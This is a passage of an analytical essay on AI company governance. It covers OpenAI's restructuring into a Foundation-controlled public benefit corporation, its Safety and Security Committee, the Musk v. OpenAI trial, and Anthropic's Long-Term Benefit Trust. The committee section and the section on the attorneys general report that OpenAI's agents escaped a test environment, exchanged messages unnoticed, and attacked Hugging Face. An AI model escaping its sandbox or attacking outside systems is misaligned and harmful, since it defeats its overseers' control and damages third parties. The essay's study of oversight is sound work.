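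Both explanations are probably partly right. The directors' mistakes explain why the revolt was so fast and so nearly unanimous, while their dependence on a few hundred researchers and one supplier explains why a single revolt was enough to defeat them. At a company with replaceable staff and several possible suppliers, a board that has mishandled a dismissal can usually appoint someone competent and wait for the anger to pass, but OpenAI's directors could not wait. The case for "drift" is weaker than the case for superstakeholders' power, because in these five days the staff and Microsoft used their power to restore a chief executive, with no safety measure at stake. How Altman's restored authority affected the mission afterwards is a separate question about the period that led to today's arrangement, in which a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation.

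In March 2024 OpenAI's new board treated the events of November 2023 mainly as a failure of procedure. It added three directors with experience at large organisations, wrote new governance guidelines, tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline could help with one weakness of 2023, since it gives staff a way to reach directors without going through the chief executive. None of these measures makes the company less dependent on its researchers or its computing supplier.

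A Lawfare article written after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 argues that the people charged with protecting the public's interest need more distance from the profit motive and from the company's ordinary chain of command. Sutskever's position illustrates the need for distance from the chain of command. He supplied the deciding vote against his own boss, at a company where he held shares, and withdrew his support for the dismissal within days.

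*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that developers could give staff more shares after three years if the company had met safety goals and avoided accidents. A board that has already drifted would be a poor judge of safety, so the chapter proposes an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short for hazards that might take decades to appear, but few researchers would accept pay that arrives decades late. The chapter also proposes raising cash with special bonds, so that the company depends less on equity. One kind requires no repayment if the company keeps to its social goals. Another is cheap debt that turns into shares, diluting everyone else's, if the company abandons those goals. With either kind, staff and investors would lose money if the company drifted. But the bonds would need buyers with billions of dollars, and according to the chapter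 there are probably too few of them.

A pluralist board, with seats for staff and investors, offers a different kind of protection. A director elected by the employees would probably have judged their mood better than Sutskever did, and Microsoft might have been slower to hire Altman if its own director had heard the evidence. But either director might also have warned Altman before the vote.

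## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation

In December 2024, a year after the failed dismissal of Altman, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business and turn the nonprofit into a philanthropy. In May 2025, it said the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it adopted its current structure, in which the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation still chooses the company's directors, but they are required to put the mission ahead of profit only in decisions about safety or security.

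### The plan of December 2024 and its opponents

OpenAI's old subsidiary capped investors' profits, and by late 2024 investors were in a position to object. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, they put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company, in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits and might get board seats. These terms penalized OpenAI for keeping its old structure, so they worked in the opposite direction to the bonds that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes. The investors had no vote on the board, but the terms gave them considerable leverage over it.

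Under the December plan, a PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would hold shares, worth about $30 billion according to press reports in January 2025, but would have no more say than any other minority shareholder.

Two groups of opponents objected on different grounds. In April 2025, nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation said OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets", TechRepublic reported. Their objection was about property. They argued that a charity must use its money and technology for its charitable purpose, so it may not transfer them to investors for less than they are worth.

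Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and advocacy groups, was more concerned about control. The nonprofit had managed the for-profit subsidiary directly, so the attorneys general, who supervise charities, could also oversee the subsidiary's decisions. If the nonprofit became a minority shareholder, the attorneys general would lose that oversight, and only shareholders could act if the company ignored its mission.

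Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI's plans first became news. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

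On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all and would also be a large shareholder of the PBC. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain objected that, under the new plan, the PBC's directors would have no duty to put the mission ahead of investors' interests. A nonprofit that appoints directors but lets them balance the mission against those interests has much less influence than one that manages the business itself.

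### What the attorneys general required

California set out its conditions in a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit signed on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the outcome with the structure of 2019 and the withdrawn plan. The main differences are these:

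| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Arrangement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business directly | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion in shares | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
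| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special rule | No special rule |

The last row shows a power the nonprofit lost. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided to keep AGI off the market. It no longer has a separate right to make that choice, though it can still object to a release on safety grounds.

The most important concession is the mission-only rule, which requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission in safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it overrides the balancing duty of section 365. The balancing duty still applies in all other matters.

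If OpenAI were the developer whose three-month delay would cost $1 billion in profit, its directors would not be allowed to weigh that loss to shareholders against the tests. They could still argue that the money would pay for research the mission needs, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. A mission as broad as benefiting all of humanity allows many commercial reasons to be restated as mission reasons. The rule has some value because it makes it hard to defend a release by citing shareholders' interests, but a board that wants to go ahead will usually find another argument.

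It also matters who decides what counts as a safety question. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the term. The size of the safety budget or the date of a launch might or might not count, and the company's directors will normally be the first to decide. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

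California also required OpenAI to publish its Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Delaware describes the Charter as the principles the PBC will use to carry out its mission. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it probably does not bind the company.

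The Conversation noticed that OpenAI's tax return for 2024 no longer had the word "safely" in its mission statement. California's memorandum ties the mission to the wording of the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax return cannot amend. Some critics, such as the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, therefore make too much of the change when they treat it as the removal of safety from the mission.

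### Shares, votes and two overlapping boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. These are ordinary shares with no cap on profit. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Two months after the restructuring closed, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. By December 2026 the Foundation had assets of $167 billion, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

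Whatever the size of these stakes, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, because it alone holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the power to appoint all of them. OpenAI says the Foundation can also replace directors at any time.

According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's certificate, the Foundation can remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* wrongly described the power to remove directors, too, as the Foundation's alone.

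Assuming one vote per share, a director with the Foundation's support was fairly safe from removal given the stakes at closing. The other shareholders held 74% of the shares, so holders of nine-tenths of those shares would have had to agree, and Microsoft could have blocked the removal by siding with the Foundation. New share issues make removal easier because they dilute the Foundation's stake. But even if investors removed a director for being too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

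The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell itself or its main assets, to issue more Class N shares, or to amend its rules in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except in some acquisitions. These protections are strong on paper, but the Foundation's board can waive any of them, and nearly all its members also run the company.

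The Foundation has eleven directors. Nine of them also sit on the company's board: Taylor, who chairs both boards; Altman; D'Angelo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Paul Nakasone; Adebayo Ogunlesi; Nicole Seligman; and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who head financial companies and joined in July 2026. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. Only Altman and D'Angelo remain from the six-member board of November 2023.

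The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. California's text refers to a "current" director, which suggests moving someone off the company's board. OpenAI instead appointed a newcomer, Christiano, in September 2026 and left the nine shared seats unchanged. Campaigners accept that this met the condition. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano is a good match. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on AI standards.

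Directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must also consider the shareholders in commercial matters. California's remedy is annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A deputy general counsel of the operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which shows how closely the two bodies are connected.

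Most of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test. *OpenAI Report Card* lists relationships that a stricter judge might question. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. D'Angelo owns a stake in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers.

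### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation supervises the company between elections of directors mainly through the Safety and Security Committee. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) gave the new committee 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who therefore helped to supervise his own work. Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. OpenAI announced that Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee when he became a director.

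Altman has since left the committee, and Kolter chairs it. Christiano is also a member. Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the nonprofit's directors who do not sit on the company's board, so any other committee member does.

A board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published, defines the committee's authority. According to the memorandum with the California Department of Justice, the committee oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions that concern safety and security.

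If the committee wanted to stop a release, it would tell the company to wait or add safeguards, and a contract would require the company to comply. If the executives went ahead anyway, the Foundation could presumably sue under the contract or replace the company's directors. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly either remedy would work. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no resistance.

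The committee has explicit power to halt a release, but its power to stop a training run or an internal test is less clear. This uncertainty mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the models involved had not been released. The committee's oversight extends to development, and "mitigation measures" could include ending a test, but neither attorney general's public summary of its powers expressly mentions that step.

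As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, but he cannot vote at them. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any further material they get on safety and security. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is also a non-voting observer, although California's agreement guarantees these rights only to the chair.

These rights help Kolter if the company's board withholds information from him. They don't help if executives also keep the board uninformed, as the old directors complained Altman did, or if the executives don't know themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in May but didn't understand what this meant, and that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were behind the attack. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee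 about earlier escapes.

A committee of part-time directors needs its own staff to find out such things. The company must give the Foundation the people, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Yet by September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight, and the Foundation still had no chief executive of its own.

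In court, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which weakens his remark as evidence, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a body that can veto releases.

### How the directors could dismiss Altman today

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI Group, so that company's board would first decide whether to dismiss him. Under Delaware's default rules, which the company's certificate or bylaws may change, a dismissal could go as follows.

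1. The nine company directors vote. If all of them attend, five votes are enough. They need no permission from Microsoft or any other investor.
2. If the vote fails, the Foundation's eleven directors can meet. They do not employ the company's chief executive, but with six votes they can remove company directors who support him.
3. The Foundation appoints replacements, who must be people willing to serve at short notice in the middle of a crisis. Kolter cannot be one of them, because the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
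4. The new company board votes again, dismisses Altman and names a successor.

If directors who sit on both boards vote the same way on each, the second step can change the result only when exactly four of the company's nine directors want to dismiss Altman. The company's board would then keep him, but Kolter and Christiano could join those four on the Foundation's board and overrule the decision by six votes to five. With five votes for dismissal, the company's board would remove him and the Foundation would not need to act. With three, adding Kolter and Christiano would give only five of the Foundation board's eleven votes.

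Before Christiano joined, four votes plus Kolter's made five of ten, short of a majority, so the Foundation's board could have overruled the company's board only if some directors had changed their votes between meetings. They are legally free to do so because they owe different duties in each role. A director could vote to keep Altman because she thinks that is good for the company, and then, at the Foundation, vote to remove herself from the company's board for having done so, but few people would.

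Shareholders have no direct part in this process. If shareholders with two-thirds of the votes opposed the dismissal, they could remove up to three of the nine company directors within a year, but the Foundation would fill the vacancies.

The legal route is therefore open, and the practical obstacles are mostly the same as in November 2023. OpenAI still depends on its researchers at least as much as it did then. It depends somewhat less on Microsoft, which gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing (Fortune, 2025), although OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

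### OpenAI's defence and the critics' case

OpenAI calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It argues that ordinary shares let the company raise money and keep talented staff, while the Foundation's stake makes the Foundation richer as the company grows. OpenAI shares directors between the boards to avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

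Sharing directors has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn more about the business, and the outside directors of 2023 knew too little about it. But Kolter gets the same information as an observer, without taking on a duty to shareholders. The Foundation's directors need access to the company's board to stay informed, and they could have it without nine shared seats.

The financial argument also has a drawback. The warrant pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold. From a valuation of $500 billion, that would mean about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. By delaying a model, the committee may reduce the Foundation's future income. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions towards speed. The directors do not receive the money themselves, so the temptation is weaker than for a founder with shares. But they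 still have a reason to protect the Foundation's income from OpenAI, because the Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and AI resilience.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, one of the harshest critics, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was an overstatement, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier. Kolter's testimony about delays has since weakened the claim further.

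Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that the outcome is worse than the old structure but much better than the December 2024 plan. It also points out that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power of appointment mostly protects them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to defend against an unwanted takeover bid from Musk.

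That case is more convincing. The Foundation kept legal control, and the mission-only rule and the committee's veto are more than a PBC ordinarily has. In terms of the two models, the company's board is now pluralist by duty in commercial matters and managerial in safety matters, with the Foundation as its single controlling holder. But the Foundation acts through its directors, and nine of the eleven would be supervising themselves. Two independent people with good access and, apparently, little staff provide most of the separation between the boards. Beyond them, only the attorneys general have clear authority to question how the Foundation uses its control.

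### What the attorneys general have done since

For most of the first year, any supervision took place in private. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter, but neither side has published anything about the meetings. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The following month, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026).

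After the Hugging Face attack, the two states that had approved OpenAI's restructuring began investigating the company. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 1 October, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware had served its own subpoena by early November.

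California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta accused the company of developing AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The suit claims public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth and speed above safety and said the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

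The attorneys general have therefore used their powers, but as far as is publicly known, these have mainly been the powers they have over any business. A claim for nuisance or unfair competition does not depend on a charity controlling OpenAI, and CBS News reports no claim under the 2025 agreement.

California could also ask the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce that agreement, or argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the mission. Such a case would probably be harder to win, because the state would have to show what part-time directors knew and what they should have done. But it would test the structure directly, whereas the present suit may force the company to secure its tests without a court ever considering whether the Foundation supervised it properly.

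### A stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. It has published no terms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the listing would change the Foundation's rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would both remain in force.

No term of California's agreement ends automatically when the company goes public. The Foundation keeps its power over the company's directors as long as it holds Class N stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock. The company would need the Foundation's written approval to give new investors votes on directors.

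The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The agreement gives the state no veto, but 21 days is enough time to prepare a lawsuit. Investors who disliked the Class N rights would have to persuade the Foundation's board to cut them. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company, which is seeking those investors' money.

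A stock market listing would matter even if every term stayed the same. Shareholders with much smaller stakes could sue over the balancing duty, because the lower threshold for listed companies would apply. The mission-only rule would help directors who had delayed a release for safety reasons, but not in a commercial dispute. Employees could sell their shares more easily, and each delayed release could affect the share price within minutes.

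However, the Class N shares would protect OpenAI from the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales blame for mission drift, because a bidder who bought all the other shares still could not appoint any directors.

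## Musk v. OpenAI: who can enforce a mission in court

While the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI, Elon Musk asked a federal court to hold the company to its founding mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The court never decided whether OpenAI had kept to the mission.

### What Musk claimed

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. He first sued in February 2024 and filed the federal case on 5 August of that year. He alleged that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by building a for-profit business on donations. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, unwind the restructuring and make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion, about the value of the nonprofit's shares in the company in October 2025 (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk had revised his demands only weeks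 before the trial, a move OpenAI called a "legal ambush" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms*, 2026).

Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. Days before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers granted his request to streamline the case, and only two claims went to the jury, according to Fortune (2026). One was breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI's leaders had taken money given for a public purpose and used it for something else. The other was unjust enrichment, the allegation that they had kept a benefit that in fairness was not theirs. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its investments. The court left his antitrust claims for a later phase.

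Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop has taken over the building and is selling the Picassos. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the law professors Daniel Hemel (New York University) and John Coates (Harvard) told the court that they found nothing wrong with OpenAI's for-profit entity and that it had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. Their testimony is a good answer to the charge that someone robbed the charity, but it is weak evidence that the charity still decides how its technology is used, because a museum could also make a fortune by selling its paintings.

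### The jury's finding of 18 May 2026

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had brought the charitable trust claim too late. They answered yes, so they did not have to decide whether anyone had breached the trust. They also found that he had brought the unjust enrichment claim too late.

Musk lost on the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, exactly three years before he filed. The cut-off for his unjust enrichment claim was August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

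The two sides disagreed about when the breach occurred. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on investors' profits. Investors were still asking OpenAI to lift the caps in late 2024, which weakens that claim. The judge had twice refused to end the case over timing because she considered the timing a factual dispute for the jury, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains.

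The jury decided only that Musk could not win on these claims. It did not decide whether OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said that it is and called the verdict "substantive", while Musk wrote afterwards that nobody who had followed the case could doubt the theft. The jurors also never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The attorneys general were not parties, so the verdict should not stop them from making the same accusation against OpenAI.

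The jury was only advisory, so the decision was formally the judge's. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be hard because the timing was a question of fact. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would therefore have to challenge the judge's findings.

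Musk could not appeal immediately because other claims in the case were still open. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the two claims he had lost. By mid-August the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the court docket. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his intention to appeal. The appeal his company xAI filed that summer was in a separate case about data centre trade secrets.

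The remaining part of the Oakland case is about competition, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's exclusive deals for technology and computing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has said she doubts these claims, given how fierce competition in AI is. In July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. If the parties settle, probably no court will answer the question about the mission.

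### What directors and executives said under oath

Much of the testimony was about whether OpenAI's directors could rely on what Altman told them. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Toner and Sutskever both stood by their earlier accounts of his dishonesty. Their agreement makes those accounts somewhat more credible because the two were on opposite sides by the end of the November 2023 crisis. Molo used this evidence to question Altman's integrity and his commitment to the mission, but the jurors did not have to decide whether they believed it.

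The trial also produced new evidence about the independence of an earlier board. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, is an executive at Musk's companies and the mother of four of his children. Testimony showed that she had passed information about OpenAI to Musk after he left, and that their romantic relationship had begun much earlier than the public knew. OpenAI's limit on directors with financial stakes could not exclude a director whose loyalty might lie with a former donor who was about to become a competitor. Her testimony may also have hurt Musk, because having a source inside OpenAI would make it hard for him to claim that he had not known what was happening there.

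The evidence about the founders' motives was unflattering to both sides. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out of it. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company and stopped funding it when they refused. In early 2018 he had proposed either a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or a merger with Tesla. He therefore objected to a for-profit OpenAI less firmly then than he did later.

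Kolter testified that his committee had twice requested a delay and met no resistance. His testimony is the best public evidence that today's board can slow a release, but it doesn't show what would happen if the executives refused. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its members are no more constrained than those of 2023. Fried overstates Altman's role in selecting the board, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and is still a director.

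### Who could bring the next case

The law gives very different powers to the people who might want to enforce a mission like OpenAI's.

| Possible enforcer | What they can sue over | Practical chance |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Misuse of their gift, where state law allows it | Low, and lower the longer the donor waits |
| Attorney general | The charity's purpose and assets, the 2025 agreement, and breaches of ordinary law | The best of the six, if the official chooses to act |
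| Shareholder of a PBC | Directors' failure to balance the required interests | Low: few qualify, and most gain from faster growth |
| Trustee or nonprofit director | Other directors' neglect of the mission | Good legal position, but colleagues must be willing to fight each other |
| Employee | Nothing about the mission as an employee; the balancing duty if they own enough shares | Very low in court |
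| Member of the public | Their own injuries, not the mission | None on the mission |

Musk's case shows that a donor can get to trial without the state's permission to sue in its name. In April 2025 OpenAI filed a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) telling the judge that California's attorney general had refused to make Musk a relator, a private person who sues in the state's name with its permission. He went to trial in his own name instead. Few donors could afford that, and fewer would have Musk's commercial reason to try. His commercial interest also let OpenAI present the suit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

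The deadline for suing is a more general problem. Mission drift is gradual, so a donor has to sue while the evidence is still weak or lose the right to. A donor who sued over the 2019 subsidiary would have had to argue that a capped-profit company fully controlled by a charity already betrayed that charity, and most judges would probably have thought that premature. By 2024 the commercial side had grown enormously and the claim looked much stronger, but the jury decided that Musk had known enough to sue before August 2021. The October 2025 restructuring is recent enough to challenge, but a donor who did so would have to explain why two attorneys general had accepted it.

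An attorney general can sue without having donated money or bought shares, and can demand documents before suing. But nobody can force an attorney general to act, and the office also has to watch every other charity and business in the state. An attorney general can also loosen terms already agreed. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, Fried would not be surprised to see the company go back to the two states and ask for changes to the 2025 agreement.

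The 2% threshold prevents almost all shareholders from suing while the company is private. The OpenAI Foundation holds more than enough shares, but most of its directors would be voting to sue themselves. After a listing, the threshold falls far enough that some long-serving employees may meet it. A researcher who met it and thought the board was neglecting the public benefit could sue on her own, but the directors could still satisfy their duty very easily. Resigning and telling an attorney general what she saw would probably be more effective.

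Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, are in a better legal position, but they would have to sue their colleagues over decisions they had failed to stop in a meeting. Anthropic's trustees have a quicker remedy, since they can elect different directors without going to court.

People outside the company can sue only over what it has done to them. Gioino reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm or violence. Such a suit can cost a company money and force it to change a product. But the family has to prove that the product caused the death, and whether the directors put profit before the mission is at most background to that claim.

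### Whether a mission binds anyone without an enforcer

A sceptic could conclude that a mission without a willing enforcer binds only the directors who already believe in it. Suppose OpenAI's directors cut testing of a new model from twelve weeks to four because a rival is about to launch, and record that an early release serves humanity. Most shareholders gain, and the Foundation's board consists largely of the same directors. The attorneys general may never hear of it, and the public has no right to sue. Kolter's committee could step in, but only if its members care enough. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, agree that the duties of a PBC do not constrain the people in charge of OpenAI, since directors must ignore investors on safety issues and may put the mission before profit on others.

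Directors also have to worry about regulators, though, and the attorneys general forced OpenAI to abandon most of its December 2024 plan. They had that power because OpenAI needed them not to object to the plan, whereas it needs no one's consent to shorten a safety test. When states have acted over particular products and incidents, they have mostly relied on laws that apply to any company, as in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) also notes a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general. Such cases give directors a reason to avoid disasters whatever they think of the mission, but directors of an AI company with no stated mission have the same reason.

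Publicity also restrains directors, and Musk's suit created plenty of it even though it failed. The case made public hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, and put Altman, Brockman and several directors under questioning. Campaigners then used the trial evidence to press California to revisit the restructuring. Investors had taken the case seriously too. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, wrote that the verdict took "a worst-case scenario off the table". Directors who expect to explain themselves under oath may take more care over a decision, but they may also write less down.

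Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that someone will enforce the mission too eagerly. In their view, people who can override investors and answer to nobody may harm the investors and set back their own cause, as they think OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Musk's demands carried a similar risk. If he had won everything, OpenAI would have lost its two most senior leaders and its main means of raising money, possibly to the benefit of rivals with no such mission, including his own company. This risk is a reason for a court to choose remedies carefully, but it does not help with the four-week test, where the more likely failure is that nobody objects.

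The sceptic is therefore wrong about large structural changes, which need a regulator's cooperation and happen in public. The sceptic is mostly right about everyday decisions on testing and release, because outsiders depend on someone inside the company to tell them about a breach.

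## Anthropic to September 2026: a trust that elects most of the board

If Anthropic's directors neglect the company's mission, the main remedy is for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to replace most of them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). The founders set up a PBC with a fairly ordinary board, rather than putting a nonprofit in charge, and then added the Trust as an unusual shareholder. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, its board was therefore pluralist by duty and by appointment, with the Trust, the common shareholders and the investors each filling some seats.

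### A shareholder without a stake

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. It had written an earlier version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first major funding round in 2021. Between then and the announcement, it worked with outside lawyers to find weaknesses in the design.

Anthropic argues that customers and suppliers can bargain over what they pay or receive, but members of the public who would be harmed by an AI accident cannot, because they have no contract with the company. A PBC's directors are allowed to consider the public's interests but have little reason to, since only shareholders can remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder" to hold directors accountable for public benefit as well as profit.

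The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has votes for directors but almost no financial value. At first, Class T elected one of five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The last increase was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company met the fundraising condition first, and the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. Anthropic said it chose the gradual approach because it wanted time to correct an experiment and thought a young company works better with simple governance.

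In the same funding round that created Class T, investors got a board seat of their own.

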